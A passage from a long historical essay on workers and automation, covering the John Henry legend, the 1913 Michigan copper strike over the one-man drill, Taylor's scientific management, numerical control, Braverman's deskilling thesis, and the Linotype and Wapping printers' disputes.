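Nelson came to the question through a verse that had puzzled earlier scholars, in which "they took John Henry to the white house" and buried him in the sand, where passing locomotives roar. While thinking about this verse, he noticed that a picture on his computer screen of the old Virginia Penitentiary in Richmond showed a white building beside a railway. Workers had found a mass grave at the site in the 1990s, which Nelson says held about 200 bodies, mostly of young Black men.

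The prison's records included a John William Henry from New Jersey. A Virginia court had convicted him of theft in 1866, when he was 19, and sentenced him to ten years, according to Publishers Weekly's review of *Steel Drivin' Man*, Nelson's 2006 book. He was 5 feet 1¼ inches tall. The prison leased him out to work on the C&O in 1868. Nelson found the contractors' papers in an archive in Cleveland, Ohio. They describe steam drills that worked next to hand drillers and broke down at Lewis Tunnel, about 40 miles from Big Bend. Nelson dates the race to September or October 1871.

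The documents show that this convict existed, that prisoners worked at Lewis Tunnel and that steam drills were there. Nobody has found a document showing that he drove steel, raced a machine or was buried in the prison grave. In *Dr. Garst Responds to Dr. Nelson's new book*, Garst criticized these gaps, and he did so again in History News Network's *On the Trail of the Real John Henry*, which includes a reply from Nelson.

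Garst and Nelson disagreed first about the name. Garst argued that John Henry was a very common pair of first names, so finding a John Henry among more than 200 convicts proved little. Nelson answered that the 1870 census listed fewer than 20 Black men called John Henry, most of them too old or too young. But that answer works only if Henry was the steel driver's surname, and nothing in the ballad shows that it was. Garst also doubted that a man barely five feet tall could have become a famous steel driver. Nelson replied that tunnel drillers had to be small because they worked in cramped spaces.

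As evidence of a race, Nelson quotes a contractor who wrote that if he did not get a boiler for his steam drill, he would "have to double on it with hammers". Nelson takes this to mean that the machine drilled one row of holes while people drilled another beside it. Garst thinks that "double" meant drilling by hand in pairs, which miners called double-jacking. He adds that the steam drills at Lewis Tunnel could probably drill only downwards, so hand drillers would have drilled the horizontal holes at the heading and would not have been competing with the machines.

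John Henry's burial place is also uncertain. The railway's contract with the prison set a $100 penalty for each convict who did not come back, and Nelson believes contractors returned dead bodies to avoid paying it. Garst replies that the contract was about returning prisoners safely and that Lewis Tunnel had its own graveyard. Nelson says that the old headstones there name only white people, and that a white cemetery would probably not have taken Black convicts.

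Garst has a simpler explanation for the "white house" verse. Singers would want their hero to lie near the president's home, and in many versions of the song he is buried elsewhere. Nelson objects that people did not commonly call that building the White House until Theodore Roosevelt became president in 1901, after the song already existed. The objection is weak because Americans had used the name informally for most of the nineteenth century, and Roosevelt only made it official.

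### Oak and Coosa Mountains, Alabama

Garst's preferred candidate comes from letters that Johnson received in the 1920s and set aside. C. C. Spencer of Salt Lake City wrote that at about 14 he had watched a former slave called John Henry Dabner race a steam drill in Alabama, on 20 September 1882. The contractor had promised Dabner $50 and a new suit if he won. The agent had a lot of trouble with the machine, and by the end of the day Dabner had drilled 27½ feet and the machine 21. Dabner then fainted, came round, said that he was blind and dying, and asked for his wife.

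Spencer put the race near "Cruzee" Mountain, which Johnson could not find. Garst guessed that this was Coosa Mountain, near Birmingham. In 1887–88 the Columbus & Western Railway dug tunnels there and through Oak Mountain, two miles away. Its chief engineer was Captain Frederick Dabney of Mississippi, whose family had owned slaves. Cummings had independently told Johnson that the race took place at Oak Mountain in 1887 and that John Henry worked for "Shay and Dabney". Local people also believed that John Henry had died outside the Oak Mountain tunnel, and in 1930 a railway magazine printed a photograph of a steel rod still stuck in the rock there.

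Spencer got enough details right that he had probably worked on that railway or known people who had. But he got the year, the railway and apparently the Mississippi town wrong, and correct names and places do not prove there was a race. Nelson objects that Garst has no evidence that steam drills were used at these tunnels or that a John Henry Dabney worked on them. Nelson also says that far more of the early witnesses placed the contest on the C&O.

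The ages do not fit very well either. Spencer thought the man he saw was 25 or 26. Garst later learned of a slave named Henry, born in 1844, who belonged to Captain Dabney's father and would have been 43 in 1887. The 1870 census lists a 20-year-old Henry Dabney, who would have been about 37 in 1887.

If the song is older than 1887, a race in Alabama that year cannot have inspired it. Four of the people who wrote or spoke to Chappell dated the song to before 1887, including two who said that people sang it while Big Bend Tunnel was being built. Garst thinks all four were wrong, because people often remember songs as older than they are and most of the other witnesses gave later dates.

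Garst puts the probability at 90 per cent for Alabama, 2 per cent for Lewis Tunnel and 1 per cent for Big Bend, leaving 7 per cent for another place or no real John Henry. These are personal estimates, and 90 per cent seems far too high when no document from the time mentions the race. A race of some kind somewhere is easier to believe, since drill makers often held demonstrations on building sites, according to e-WV, the online West Virginia encyclopedia. Singers may have combined several races into one.

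### Convicts and rock dust

Free drillers at Lewis Tunnel faced competition from convicts as well as from the steam drill. In BackStory's *Died With A Hammer In His Hand*, Nelson explains that the C&O first used free miners there, both Black and white. When they went on strike in about 1870 because of bad air in the tunnel, the railway brought in 100 to 200 convicts to finish the work. It had to complete its tunnels by 1872 to get the rights to the whole route from Richmond to the Ohio River.

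Virginia had plenty of prisoners to lease. After the Civil War the state turned many minor offences into felonies and used the new laws to imprison large numbers of Black men. Three-quarters of the men in the penitentiary were white in 1864, but by 1869 four-fifths were Black. These men could not refuse the work or legally leave it. The miners lost much of whatever bargaining power their skill had given them once the railway could force prisoners to do the job.

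The tunnel was also deadly because drilling and blasting filled the air with tiny particles of crystalline rock, which cause the lung disease silicosis. Drillers can keep the dust down by wetting the rock, but Nelson says these crews did not. He estimated in an interview that nearly everyone forced to work on the tunnels died within five or six years. That may be too sweeping, but the prison surgeon did attribute many convicts' deaths to Lewis Tunnel. The Library of Virginia notes that the steam drills almost certainly made the dust worse, whether or not they made the work easier. Nelson believes the dust also killed John Henry.

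Nelson's account changes the meaning of the legend a good deal, because the John Henry of the ballad chooses to race the machine, while Nelson's convict had no choice about working in the tunnel.

### Hammer songs and later uses of the legend

The ballad is usually fast, but workers also sang slower hammer songs about John Henry, timed to their hammer blows. One that Johnson collected goes, "This old hammer / Killed John Henry, / Can't kill me". Nelson thinks that crews sang these songs slowly to keep the pace down. Workers set a shared pace and shunned anyone who exceeded it, so in these songs John Henry is a warning against working too fast. Johnson points out that the words may have meant something else to people who believed that a partner's hammer had hit John Henry. Scholars still disagree about whether the hammer songs or the ballad came first.

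Black workers took the song north when they moved to cities such as Chicago and New York during and after the First World War. White workers liked it too. Fiddlin' John Carson, an early country singer who had worked in a textile mill, made it his second recording, and it became a hit. According to Nelson, many buyers of country records had left farming for jobs like Carson's. Mill owners were making these workers tend more and more looms, a practice known as the stretch-out, and the workers understood a song about trying to keep up with a machine.

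The musician Charles Seeger heard the song as a protest against capitalism, and the Communist Party used John Henry to organise Black workers. In the 1940s the US government broadcast the song to its troops and to resistance fighters in Europe as evidence that Black and white Americans were united, although, if Nelson is right, it began as a lament for Black prisoners. The civil-rights movement later adopted John Henry as a symbol of Black dignity. e-WV mentions that he has also been presented as a Southerner standing up to shoddy goods from the North. People have since compared him with the chess champions and other experts who took on computers.

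### Machine drills in the Michigan copper mines

Nelson says that by 1880 no one could beat a steam drill. In the Lake Superior mines, the big change came at the end of the 1870s, when the Rand Drill Company began selling a smaller drill that two people could operate. Fifteen of the district's 20 working mines adopted it between 1879 and 1883, and by 1883 the five largest producers had 138 in use.

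The historian Larry Lankton studied how this affected employment. According to the Daily Mining Gazette's (2023) summary of his findings, Calumet and Hecla, the district's largest mining company, had increased its output by 1882 with 20 per cent fewer miners. Each miner was therefore producing over 25 per cent more. The company had also replaced black powder with more powerful explosives, so the drill was not the only cause.

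The shift to machine drilling caused surprisingly little conflict in the Lake Superior copper district. *Cradle to Grave* (Lankton, 1991) describes the district's first fifty years, up to about 1890, as remarkably harmonious, even though large companies were wiping out traditional ways of working. In some places, hand drilling lasted until the early twentieth century.

Conflict came later, over a lighter drill that needed only one operator. The companies had known about such drills for at least a decade when they announced in November 1912 that they would use them throughout the mines. The Daily Mining Gazette's *Miners, managers and one-man drills* (2016) explains why many people objected. The Western Federation of Miners, a union, said the new drill would put half the miners out of work. A miner would also have to work alone, with nobody nearby to help after an accident. Miners called the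 drill a "widow-maker", according to Michigan Tech, whose archives hold many of the district's records. Their fear was reasonable, since 63 men had died in the district's mines in 1911.

Less skilled workers had a different reason to oppose the one-man drill. Many immigrants started as trammers, who loaded rock into cars and pushed the cars away, and hoped to become miners later. Fewer mining jobs would leave them with little chance of promotion. Michigan Tech notes that earlier disputes had rarely united skilled and unskilled workers, but the drill brought them together.

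Managers replied that cheaper drilling would make poorer rock worth mining, so they would eventually need more miners. Miners who already used the drill did earn more. At Calumet and Hecla, average pay rose 18 per cent, from $2.83 to $3.34 a shift. But this was little comfort to partners who lost their jobs, and many miners who earned more with the drill still did not feel safe using it.

The miners went on strike on 23 July 1913, after managers refused to negotiate. In *The Copper Miners Strike*, an account sympathetic to the union, Dougherty (1913) counted 15,000 workers on strike or locked out. The strikers wanted the companies to recognise the union, pay at least $3 a day, limit the working day to eight hours and abolish the one-man drill.

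It is hard to say how much of the strike was about the drill. In another article, *The Copper Miners Strike*, the socialist writer McGurty (1913) called the drill a "man-killer" and the last straw for the miners, but he also complained of low wages, cheating over contracts and shifts of up to 13 hours. Dougherty thought union recognition was the main demand. The union's strike ballot mentioned wages, hours and working conditions but not the drill. The drill probably mattered most because it gave miners and trammers, who had different complaints, something to oppose together.

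The companies brought in nearly 2,000 armed guards, and the governor sent about 2,500 National Guardsmen, according to the Samuel Gompers Papers, a documentary history project. The authorities arrested about 600 strikers for inciting riots and another 500 for breaking a court order against picketing. Mine owners rejected settlement proposals from the union's president and the US Department of Labor. On Christmas Eve, somebody shouted "Fire!" at a crowded party for strikers' families in Calumet. There was no fire, but 73 people, most of them children, died in the rush to get out.

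The strike ended in 1914. The National Park Service brochure *Keweenaw National Historical Park* (2008) says that both sides made concessions, but the companies never recognised the union and they kept the one-man drill. The managers' prediction that the drill would create more mining jobs is hard to test, because the district was already struggling to compete with cheaper mines in the West. Its mines became deeper and more expensive to work, and by 1968 all but one had closed.

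## From time study to numerically controlled machines, 1880–1980

While Michigan miners were striking over the one-man drill, managers in other American industries were trying to take over skilled work by studying it. They began with machinists, who shape metal parts on power-driven tools. A lathe, for example, spins a piece of metal against a cutting tool that shaves it down to size. By the 1870s a steam engine supplied the force, but the machinist still chose the tool, the speed and the depth of the cut.

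Much of this knowledge stayed inside the trade. The Wilson Quarterly's *Frederick Taylor's Apprenticeship* describes a test that Frederick Winslow Taylor, the son of a wealthy family, failed at a Philadelphia pump works in 1874. The head of the shop showed him a foot rule with lines but no numbers, put a knife point on one of the lines and asked for the measurement. Taylor later became the best-known advocate of writing such knowledge down and giving it to managers.

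### Taylor's plan for workers' knowledge

Taylor joined the Midvale Steel Company in 1878 and soon became a gang boss, a low-level supervisor. In *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911), he recalled that the machinists had agreed to produce about a third of what he considered a good day's work, and drove out newcomers who exceeded it. He fought them with dismissals, pay cuts and fines. They broke their machines and blamed him for overstraining the equipment. Output eventually rose, but Taylor admitted to his workman friends that he would have resisted too in their place, as Snow notes in *How Middle Management Made the Modern World*.

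Taylor concluded that managers were weak because they did not know how long a job should take. Workers had a good reason to keep them from finding out. If an employer who paid by the piece learned that people could work faster, he could cut the pay per piece until they earned no more than before.

Under Taylor's system, which he called scientific management, managers would take on "the burden of gathering together all of the traditional knowledge" that workers held and reduce it to rules and formulae. A planning office would write instructions for each job at least a day ahead, specifying the method and the time allowed. A worker who finished on time would earn 30 to 100 per cent extra. Taylor argued that workers could not work out these rules themselves because they were busy at their machines, and that anyone who found a better method would keep it secret to earn more.

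Taylor made codifying workers' knowledge a deliberate policy, relying mainly on stopwatches and experiments. Software developers later tried to codify knowledge by interviewing experts, and AI companies now pay experts to help train their models.

### The metal-cutting experiments

For every job, machinists had to decide how fast the metal should move past the tool and how far the tool should advance with each turn, a distance called the feed. In 1880 Taylor got permission to find the best speeds and feeds by experiment. He expected the work to take six months, but it took about 26 years. His teams used ten machines, recorded between 30,000 and 50,000 experiments, and cut more than 800,000 pounds of steel and iron into chips, at a cost of $150,000 to $200,000. He presented the results to American engineers in a 1906 address, *On the art of cutting metals*.

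The answer depended on twelve variables. The hardness of the metal mattered most, since a machinist could cut very soft steel 100 times as fast as the hardest metal. The best tool steel allowed seven times the speed of ordinary tempered steel, and a stream of water on the tool added 41 per cent. Changing the angle of the tool's edge added barely 2 per cent. The experiments took so long because the team had to hold eleven variables steady while it changed the twelfth.

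Taylor's team expressed the results as formulae, such as V = 90 / T^(1/8), where V is the cutting speed and T is how long the tool must last between sharpenings. Because the formula uses the eighth root of T, speed falls slowly as T rises. A tool that must last 90 minutes instead of 20 has to run only about 17 per cent slower.

Working out the speed and feed from all twelve variables by ordinary calculation would have taken a good mathematician two to six hours, often longer than the job itself. Several well-known mathematicians told Taylor there was no quick method. After about fifteen years of occasional work, his team produced a special slide rule, which his colleague Carl Barth described to engineers. A machinist who knew no mathematics could set its scales for the job and read off the speed and feed in under half a minute.

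Taylor tested the method at a company with about 300 workers. A good mechanic there had made the same parts on the same machine for ten to twelve years. With the slide rule, Taylor's team made those parts two and a half to nine times as fast, though it also changed the machine's pulleys and reshaped the tools. Taylor wrote that within three years output per worker across the company had more than doubled and average daily pay had risen by about 35 per cent. If so, the labour cost of each product fell by about a third or more.

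These are Taylor's own figures, but the experiments were serious research. The experiments do not quite match his description of gathering traditional knowledge, because no machinist knew the formulae. At least for speeds and feeds, the slide rule was better than the machinists' judgement it replaced. Timing workers' hand movements came closer to collecting what they already knew.

### The pig-iron story

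Taylor's most famous example involved almost no craft. The Bethlehem Steel Company had 80,000 tons of pig iron, cast in bars of about 92 pounds, to load onto railway wagons. According to Taylor, about 75 men were each loading an average of 12½ tons a day, and he calculated that a first-class man should load 47 or 48. He picked a labourer he called Schmidt and offered him $1.85 a day instead of $1.15 if he did exactly as he was told. A man with a watch told Schmidt when to lift and when to rest, and by half past five Schmidt had loaded 47½ tons, more than 1,150 bars. Schmidt earned about 60 per cent more for nearly four times the work, so the labour cost of a ton fell from 9.2 cents to 3.9.

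Taylor said that others followed until the whole gang worked at this rate. Snow's account is messier. In March 1899 two of Taylor's assistants had ten fast workers load iron at top speed, a rate of more than 75 tons a day each. The assistants knew that nobody could keep this up, so they took off an arbitrary 40 per cent for rest. The workers, who were Hungarian, refused to be paid by the ton, and the company fired them. Seven other men agreed to try it, but only five turned up, then three the next day, and only one, Henry Noll, carried on. He was the real Schmidt, but the conversation in which Taylor recruits him, with its mocking German accent, is invented.

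Other historians agree that the story is unreliable. Wrege and Hodgetts (2000), in *Frederick W. Taylor's 1899 pig iron observations*, checked it against primary sources and judged it erroneous. American Heritage reports earlier research that found it "mainly fiction". Taylor may not have invented all of it. A *Letter to the Editor* blames his associate Morris Cooke, a former newspaper reporter, for embellishing the version Taylor told in his talks.

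Taylor used the Schmidt story to argue that even the simplest labour had a science that the labourer could not understand. A target based on an arbitrary 40 per cent deduction is poor evidence for that. Locke (1982) defends Taylor in *The Ideas of Frederick W. Taylor*, arguing that he was fundamentally right about time study, standard methods, targets and rest breaks, and that most criticism of him is unjustified. Locke may be right, but the metal-cutting research supports Taylor much better than the Schmidt story does.

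### Resistance to the stopwatch

In a socialist pamphlet of 1911, the union leader Bill Haywood and his co-author Frank Bohn wrote that "the manager's brains are under the workman's cap". They argued that profits came from owning industry, not from the owners' own work. The labour historian David Montgomery later borrowed the phrase to describe how much craftsmen knew about production that their managers did not. Haywood and Bohn thought the Luddites had been foolish to break machines, and wanted workers to own the machines instead.

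Craft unions understood what Taylor wanted. In 1916 a leader of the moulders' union, whose members made the moulds for metal castings, warned against "the separation of craft knowledge from craft skill". He thought machinery was one cause, but a more dangerous one was employers collecting the knowledge and handing it back as small instructions, until the craftsman became "an animated tool of the management". Davis quotes this warning in *The stopwatch and the wooden shoe* and argues that scientific management was about power, not efficiency. In the rubber factories of Akron, Ohio, an expert with a stopwatch timed the fastest workers in a department, and managers then set everyone's pay by those workers' output. After a strike there in 1913, employers told senators that they had got 40 per cent more production from the same number of men.

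The best-known revolt took place at Watertown Arsenal, an Army factory in Massachusetts. Aitken's *Scientific Management in Action* describes how it began in August 1911, when a foundry worker refused to be timed with a stopwatch and his colleagues walked out. The dispute reached Congress, where William Wilson, a former official of the miners' union, wrote *Report favoring H. 25305* in support of a bill to ban stopwatch studies of government employees.

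Congress put a similar ban into the Army's budget for 1916. The act, passed in 1915 and available on GovInfo, withheld the salary of any manager who timed a worker's job or movements "with a stop watch or other time-measuring device". It also banned bonuses, except for suggestions that improved the plant or saved money. Congress renewed such bans for decades, but they applied only to work paid for by the government, so private employers could still time their workers.

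Taylor insisted that his system removed the reasons for conflict. When he testified before the federal Commission on Industrial Relations in 1914, its lawyer, William Thompson, asked who decided when a worker and an owner disagreed about a time study. Taylor replied that the "code of laws" he had discovered would decide. Thompson answered that a code of laws "is an inanimate thing and cannot decide anything". Taylor conceded that workers could not choose the investigator. The commission's investigators found strikes at several workplaces that used scientific management, though Taylor had denied there had been any.

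Taylor's control over workers was weaker in practice than on paper. Snow thinks Taylor's reorganisation of factory space and his accounting methods made far more difference to his clients than his schemes for managing workers. But the ideas spread, and according to Davis, basic manufacturing industries in the United States had introduced the main elements of scientific management by the time the country entered the First World War.

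### Two ways to automate a lathe

Taylor's slide rule showed machinists what settings to use, but they still had to operate the machine. After the Second World War, engineers developed two ways to make a machine tool move by itself.

In record-playback, which General Electric demonstrated in the late 1940s, a machinist made one part by hand while equipment recorded the tool's movements on magnetic tape. Playing back the tape drove motors that repeated the movements, so the machine could make more parts without the machinist working the controls. Nobody had to put the machinist's skill into words or equations. But the tape recorded only the machinist's movements, not the reasons for them, so the machine would not slow down when the tool started to chatter, as a machinist would.

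John Parsons, a Michigan manufacturer of helicopter rotor blades, wanted to cut curved shapes by calculating the positions of many points along them. The US Air Force gave him a contract in 1949, and he brought in the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to help. MIT demonstrated a working numerically controlled machine in 1952. A programmer turned the drawing of a part into a list of positions and speeds and punched it into paper tape. The machine's controller read the tape and moved the tool from one position to the next. The programmer could prepare the tape in an office, even if no machinist had ever made the part.

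The historian David Noble argued in *Forces of Production* (1984) that technical merit alone did not explain why numerical control beat record-playback. Record-playback worked and was simpler to program, but it left machinists in control of the program, which many managers disliked after the great strikes of 1945–46. One GE engineer told Noble that record-playback let the machinist control speeds, feeds and output, while numerical control gave that power to management. Noble also pointed to engineers at MIT, who liked formal, mathematical solutions, and to the Air Force, which paid for more than 100 of the new machines in its contractors' factories, so the contractors had little reason to worry about cost.

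Numerical control also had technical advantages over recording a machinist's movements. Some aircraft parts had curved surfaces that a tool could cut accurately only by moving in several directions at once. If no machinist could make such a part by hand, there was nothing to record. A recording also preserved the machinist's mistakes and pauses. If the design changed, the machinist might have to make the part again for a new recording, while a programmer could often just change some numbers.

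These reasons explain the Air Force's choice well, but they are less convincing for the simpler parts that machinists cut every day in ordinary workshops. Noble's argument is stronger there, though he could not show that record-playback would have succeeded if manufacturers had kept developing it. The preferences of some managers also do not prove that control was the deciding reason everywhere. Factories later used record-playback to program paint-spraying robots by having a skilled painter guide the robot's arm, because the movement was easy to demonstrate but hard to describe.

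Numerical control gave managers less control than they wanted. Castings varied, tools wore out and programs contained errors, so someone who understood the work still had to watch the machine and step in. Noble describes how, from 1968, managers at GE's factory in Lynn, Massachusetts, experimented with giving operators of these machines more say over how they organised their work. GE ended the experiment in 1975, and Noble believed that managers feared losing control of the shop floor. The machines also spread slowly, and were only about 2 per cent of American machine tools in the late 1970s.

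### *Player Piano*

The novelist Kurt Vonnegut worked in GE's publicity department in Schenectady, New York, from 1947 to 1951. In his first novel, *Player Piano* (1952), engineers choose Rudy Hertz, the best machinist in the factory, and record his movements at a lathe on tape. Rudy is proud to be chosen. The tape then runs a whole group of lathes, and he and the other machinists lose their jobs. Years later, in a bar, he puts a coin in a player piano, which plays recorded music by moving its own keys, and remarks that you can almost see a ghost sitting at them.

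Rudy's scene describes record-playback almost exactly, although Vonnegut told *Playboy* in 1973 that the book came from seeing a computer-operated milling machine, which sounds more like numerical control. In the novel, people without the right test scores have to join the army or a public-works corps. The basics are cheap and nobody starves, but most people feel useless. Even engineers can be replaced, and one of them, Bud Calhoun, loses his job because he invents a device that does it. When a revolt destroys the machines, some of the rebels start repairing them almost at once because they enjoy the work.

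### Braverman's deskilling thesis

Harry Braverman, a former coppersmith who became a publisher, argued in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) that employers in general try to separate planning from doing and reserve the planning for management, as Taylor had proposed. Employers buy workers' time, but how much work gets done depends on how the workers use it, and workers who understand the job better than their managers can decide that for themselves. Braverman thought that competition between companies drove this separation, and he expected it to spread from factories to offices. He considered numerical control a clear example.

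Splitting work also makes it cheaper, as the mathematician Charles Babbage pointed out in 1832. Suppose a job takes ten hours, but only two of them need a machinist, who costs $3 an hour. Someone paid $1 an hour can do the rest. Having the machinist do the whole job costs $30, while splitting it costs $14, even if nobody works any faster. Employers therefore have a reason other than control to deskill work. This makes Braverman's theory hard to test, because deskilling usually brings both cheaper labour and tighter control.

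### Hand and machine work in the 1899 study

The best evidence on early deskilling comes from an 1899 US Department of Labor study. It compared hand and machine methods for 672 products, mostly manufactured goods. For each method, it listed every operation, who did it, how long it took and whether a machine provided the power. Two workers making 100 pairs of cheap men's boots by hand performed 83 operations in about 1,437 hours. In the factory, 113 workers made the same number in about 154 hours, using 122 operations.

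The economists Jeremy Atack, Robert Margo and Paul Rhode turned the study into a modern dataset. In *Mechanization Takes Command?* (2022), they found that factories used steam or other mechanical power for about half their operations, but that it explained only a quarter to a third of their advantage in speed. A finer division of labour and larger batches also mattered. Braverman was therefore right to look at how employers organised work as well as machines. The boots show how far employers could divide a job that two people had once known how to do.

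Factories also needed people for work that small workshops did not have, such as running steam engines and supervising others, so the study records new kinds of work as well as lost skills. Its evidence is limited because the investigators did not choose products at random, and many of the hand methods came from decades earlier. They recorded times and pay but did not directly measure how long each job took to learn.

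The boots also provide a check on Taylor's argument, which he based on shoes, that machines create work. He guessed that a working man had once bought a pair every five years and now bought one or two a year, five to ten times as many. But the factory needed only about a ninth of the labour for each pair. At one pair a year, each customer would have supported little more than half as much shoemaking work as before, and at two, slightly more than before. Taylor's claim that the industry employed relatively more people than ever may be true, but his guess supports it only near the top of its range. It also doesn't show whether the new jobs were any good for a trained shoemaker.

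### Skill in the twentieth century

In *The Origins of Technology-Skill Complementarity* (1998), Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz accept that early factories replaced craftsmen with less skilled workers. But they find that from about 1909, electric motors and continuous production, in which materials flow through a plant without stopping, raised the demand for skill. These methods needed fewer people to carry and feed materials, and more to install and maintain complicated equipment. Industries that used more machinery and purchased electricity paid their manual workers more between 1909 and 1929, and employed better-educated ones in 1940.

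This is strong evidence that machines don't always deskill work. But Goldin and Katz measured schooling and pay, whereas Braverman cared about whether workers understood and controlled what they did. A machine operator with a high-school diploma might be well paid and still only follow instructions.

The answer also depends on which workers one counts. In a 2013 paper, Katz and Margo found that craftsmen's share of American manufacturing jobs fell from 1850 into the early twentieth century, while the shares of less skilled workers and office staff both rose. Across the whole economy, though, the share of low-skill jobs fell and the share of middle-skill jobs stayed steady. Braverman was largely right about craftsmen in manufacturing, but his theory does not describe American workers as a whole. Critics also objected that he started from the craftsman, when many nineteenth-century workers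 were servants or labourers with no craft to lose.

Other critics thought he had portrayed managers as too powerful and too uniform. The economist Andrew Friedman argued in 1977 that employers often give skilled workers some freedom because it makes them more cooperative. The sociologist Michael Burawoy worked for ten months as a machine operator in an engine factory near Chicago in the mid-1970s. His book *Manufacturing Consent* (1979) describes operators who treated their production targets as a game. They held back output when exceeding a target might lead managers to raise it, much as Taylor's machinists had done at Midvale a century earlier.

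Employers also used the same machines in different ways. In 1983 a team including the sociologist Arndt Sorge compared British and West German companies that had newer machine tools with built-in computer controls. British companies tended to leave programming to a separate planning department. German companies more often let operators write or change programs at the machine, partly because so many operators had completed an apprenticeship.

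## Typesetters, musicians and telephone operators, 1885–1986

American machinists had little say in who would program the new machine tools. Printers had faced a similar question in the 1880s, when a machine began to set type, and their union secured the job of running it for its own members. Theatre musicians also had a strong union, but it struggled to use its strength against recorded sound. Telephone operators had almost no bargaining power by the time automatic switching replaced most of them.

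### The Linotype

The economist George Barnett wrote in *Chapters on Machinery and Labor* (1926) that typesetting in 1887 was essentially the same craft as in the sixteenth century. A compositor picked metal letters from a case one at a time, arranged them in a line and adjusted the spaces until the line filled the column. After printing, somebody had to sort every letter back into the case.

The Linotype, which the *New York Tribune* began using in 1886, removed most of this handling. The operator typed, and each key released a small brass mould for one letter. When the line was nearly full, wedges spread the words to the right width and the machine cast the whole line as a single bar of metal. It then returned the moulds to storage, and printers could melt the bars down again after printing. An early trade-journal article, which Today in Science History reprints, reported that Linotypes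 had done nearly all the *Tribune*'s typesetting for more than two years.

Printers measured output in ems, squares of space as wide as the type is high. A hand compositor averaged no more than about 1,000 ems an hour and a Linotype operator 4,000 to 6,000, though beginners were slower. By January 1904 the United States and Canada had about 7,500 Linotypes, many of them running two or three shifts a day. Barnett calculated that the machines could do the work of 36,000 hand compositors. They needed only about 11,000 operators, so some 25,000 jobs would have disappeared if the amount of printing had stayed the same.

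But the amount of printing grew, and the actual losses were much smaller. In 15 New York printing offices that had installed 293 Linotypes by 1895, the number of printers fell from 1,512 to 968, a loss of fewer than two per machine. Newspapers then used the cheaper typesetting to print more pages. Printers and publishers generally agreed that offices that had bought Linotypes around 1895 employed as many printers by 1900 as before the purchase.

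### How the printers' union secured the machine

In 1888, when North America had fewer than 100 typesetting machines, the International Typographical Union's convention recommended accepting them. A year later the union ruled that only trained printers could operate them in offices under its control. Some local unions bought or rented machines so that members could practise. They also let employers pay members less while they learned, which gave employers less reason to bring in experts from other cities. For most of the 1890s the union kept apprentices almost entirely off the machines, because it wanted those jobs to go to compositors who had lost their work.

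The union used the machine mainly to win shorter hours. In 1891 a New York hand compositor who set 1,000 ems an hour earned $4 for a ten-hour day. In 1904 the union's minimum for a machine operator on the day shift was also $4, but for eight hours. If the operator set 4,000 ems an hour, the labour cost of 1,000 ems was 12½ cents, down from 40 cents by hand. Printers therefore got more free time and a higher hourly wage, while most of the saving went to publishers and later, through competition, to their customers.

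Not every compositor benefited from the Linotype. Older workers who could not operate the keyboard fast enough made up most of the unemployed. Some moved to small towns that had no machines, and others left printing. Unemployment was worst from 1894 to 1896, during a general depression, so the Linotype was not the only cause.

Union leaders credited the outcome to their own strength, but Barnett thought this only partly explained it. Employers in several cities had tried unskilled operators and given up. Non-union offices, which could hire anyone, also chose printers. A Linotype operator still needed nearly everything a compositor knew, except the layout of the type case, and had to apply it faster. The union's rule worked because hiring printers was already profitable for employers.

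Barnett's argument is less convincing about women, who made up about 15 per cent of American printers and compositors in 1900 but only 5 per cent of machine operators in 1904. He took the lower share as a sign that employers had not turned to cheaper labour, but union rules may have kept women out. In Melbourne, according to the city's Old Treasury Building museum, compositors' unions demanded that only men trained as compositors be allowed to use the Linotype. Two Melbourne newspapers dismissed more than two-thirds of their typesetting staff, and the remaining operators became some of the best-paid people in printing.

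American stonecutters tried the opposite policy. In 1899 their Chicago union forced contractors to stop using planers, machines that smoothed stone and cut mouldings, but the ban lasted only about a year. By 1915 machines had probably driven half the country's stonecutters out of the trade. The printers' policy might not have saved them either, because contractors had been running the planers with ordinary labourers, and concrete and terra cotta were taking much of the market that cheaper stone might have won.

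### Lifetime jobs in New York

Computers removed the technical advantage that had protected printers. Software could divide text into lines and send it to a machine that set type photographically, so a newspaper no longer needed a compositor at the keyboard. The union could still stop the presses, and in 1962–63 New York printers led by Bertram Powers shut down seven newspapers for 114 days. In *The Long Goodbye*, Sherman (2012) describes the strike as a conflict over technological disruption and says it helped put four of the papers out of business.

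By the mid-1960s the New York printers had won a veto over automation at newspapers. When the *New York Post* wanted to install a typesetting computer, Powers demanded half the wages it would save. The publisher, Dorothy Schiff, refused and gave up the computer, according to Time's *Newsmen v. Printers*.

The veto was valuable only while newspapers could not print without the union. In 1973 Powers disguised himself as an apprentice to get into a trade show, where a salesman told him that the new equipment could make unionised printers irrelevant. In May 1974 the union struck the *Daily News* and found that the paper could produce two million copies a day without its members, as History of Information recounts.

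Powers still negotiated a favorable deal that July. The *Times* and the *Daily News* won the right to automate fully, and in return they effectively guaranteed the jobs of 1,785 printers, 810 of them at the *Times*. Members approved the eleven-year contract by 1,009 votes to 41, according to Time's *New York Goes Modern*. The *Times* printed its last Linotype edition on 2 July 1978, as History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation* records.

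Publishers who could already print without the union probably agreed to this because they valued a peaceful changeover and because the cost of the guarantee would fall every time a printer retired. The guarantee protected current printers but gave newspapers no reason to replace them when they left. The historian Joshua Freeman, in *A Useful and Remunerative Job*, finds the same pattern in several New York trades, where unions had some success in protecting members' jobs but less in preserving those jobs for later generations. Some employers eventually bought the guarantees back. In Detroit, newspapers offered about 90 printers with lifetime jobs $70,000 each to retire early, according to the printers' union, the CWA.

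### Wapping

British newspaper printers lost a similar fight completely. In January 1986 Rupert Murdoch moved four national newspapers from Fleet Street, the traditional centre of the British press, to a plant that his company, News International, had secretly equipped at Wapping in east London. The print unions went on strike, and the company dismissed about 5,500 strikers. Murdoch had already arranged for members of the electricians' union to run the plant, according to the Marx Memorial Library's *Wapping Dispute*. Picketing continued for a year, but the print unions gave up in February 1987.

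*The Wapping Dispute*, by the TUC, Britain's trade union federation, says the new equipment would have put 90 per cent of the printers out of work. But it did not require the company to dismiss them without a settlement. Tony Burke, a former union branch president, argued at a History & Policy seminar (2011) that printers had been negotiating over new technology in good faith while Murdoch prepared to move without them. Tony Dubbins, in *Wapping was never about technology*, says the real aim was to break the unions.

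Both men were on the losing side, but a letter from the company's solicitors supports part of their case. Their advice, reproduced in MayDay Rooms' *The Sack*, was that the cheapest way for the company to get rid of its workforce, if it ever needed to, would be to dismiss people while they were on strike. British law allowed this, and the electricians' deal meant the papers could keep appearing. The printers also caused some of their own problems. *Fatally Divided*, an academic study of the dispute, examines how far divisions within and between the unions contributed to their defeat.

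### Music without musicians

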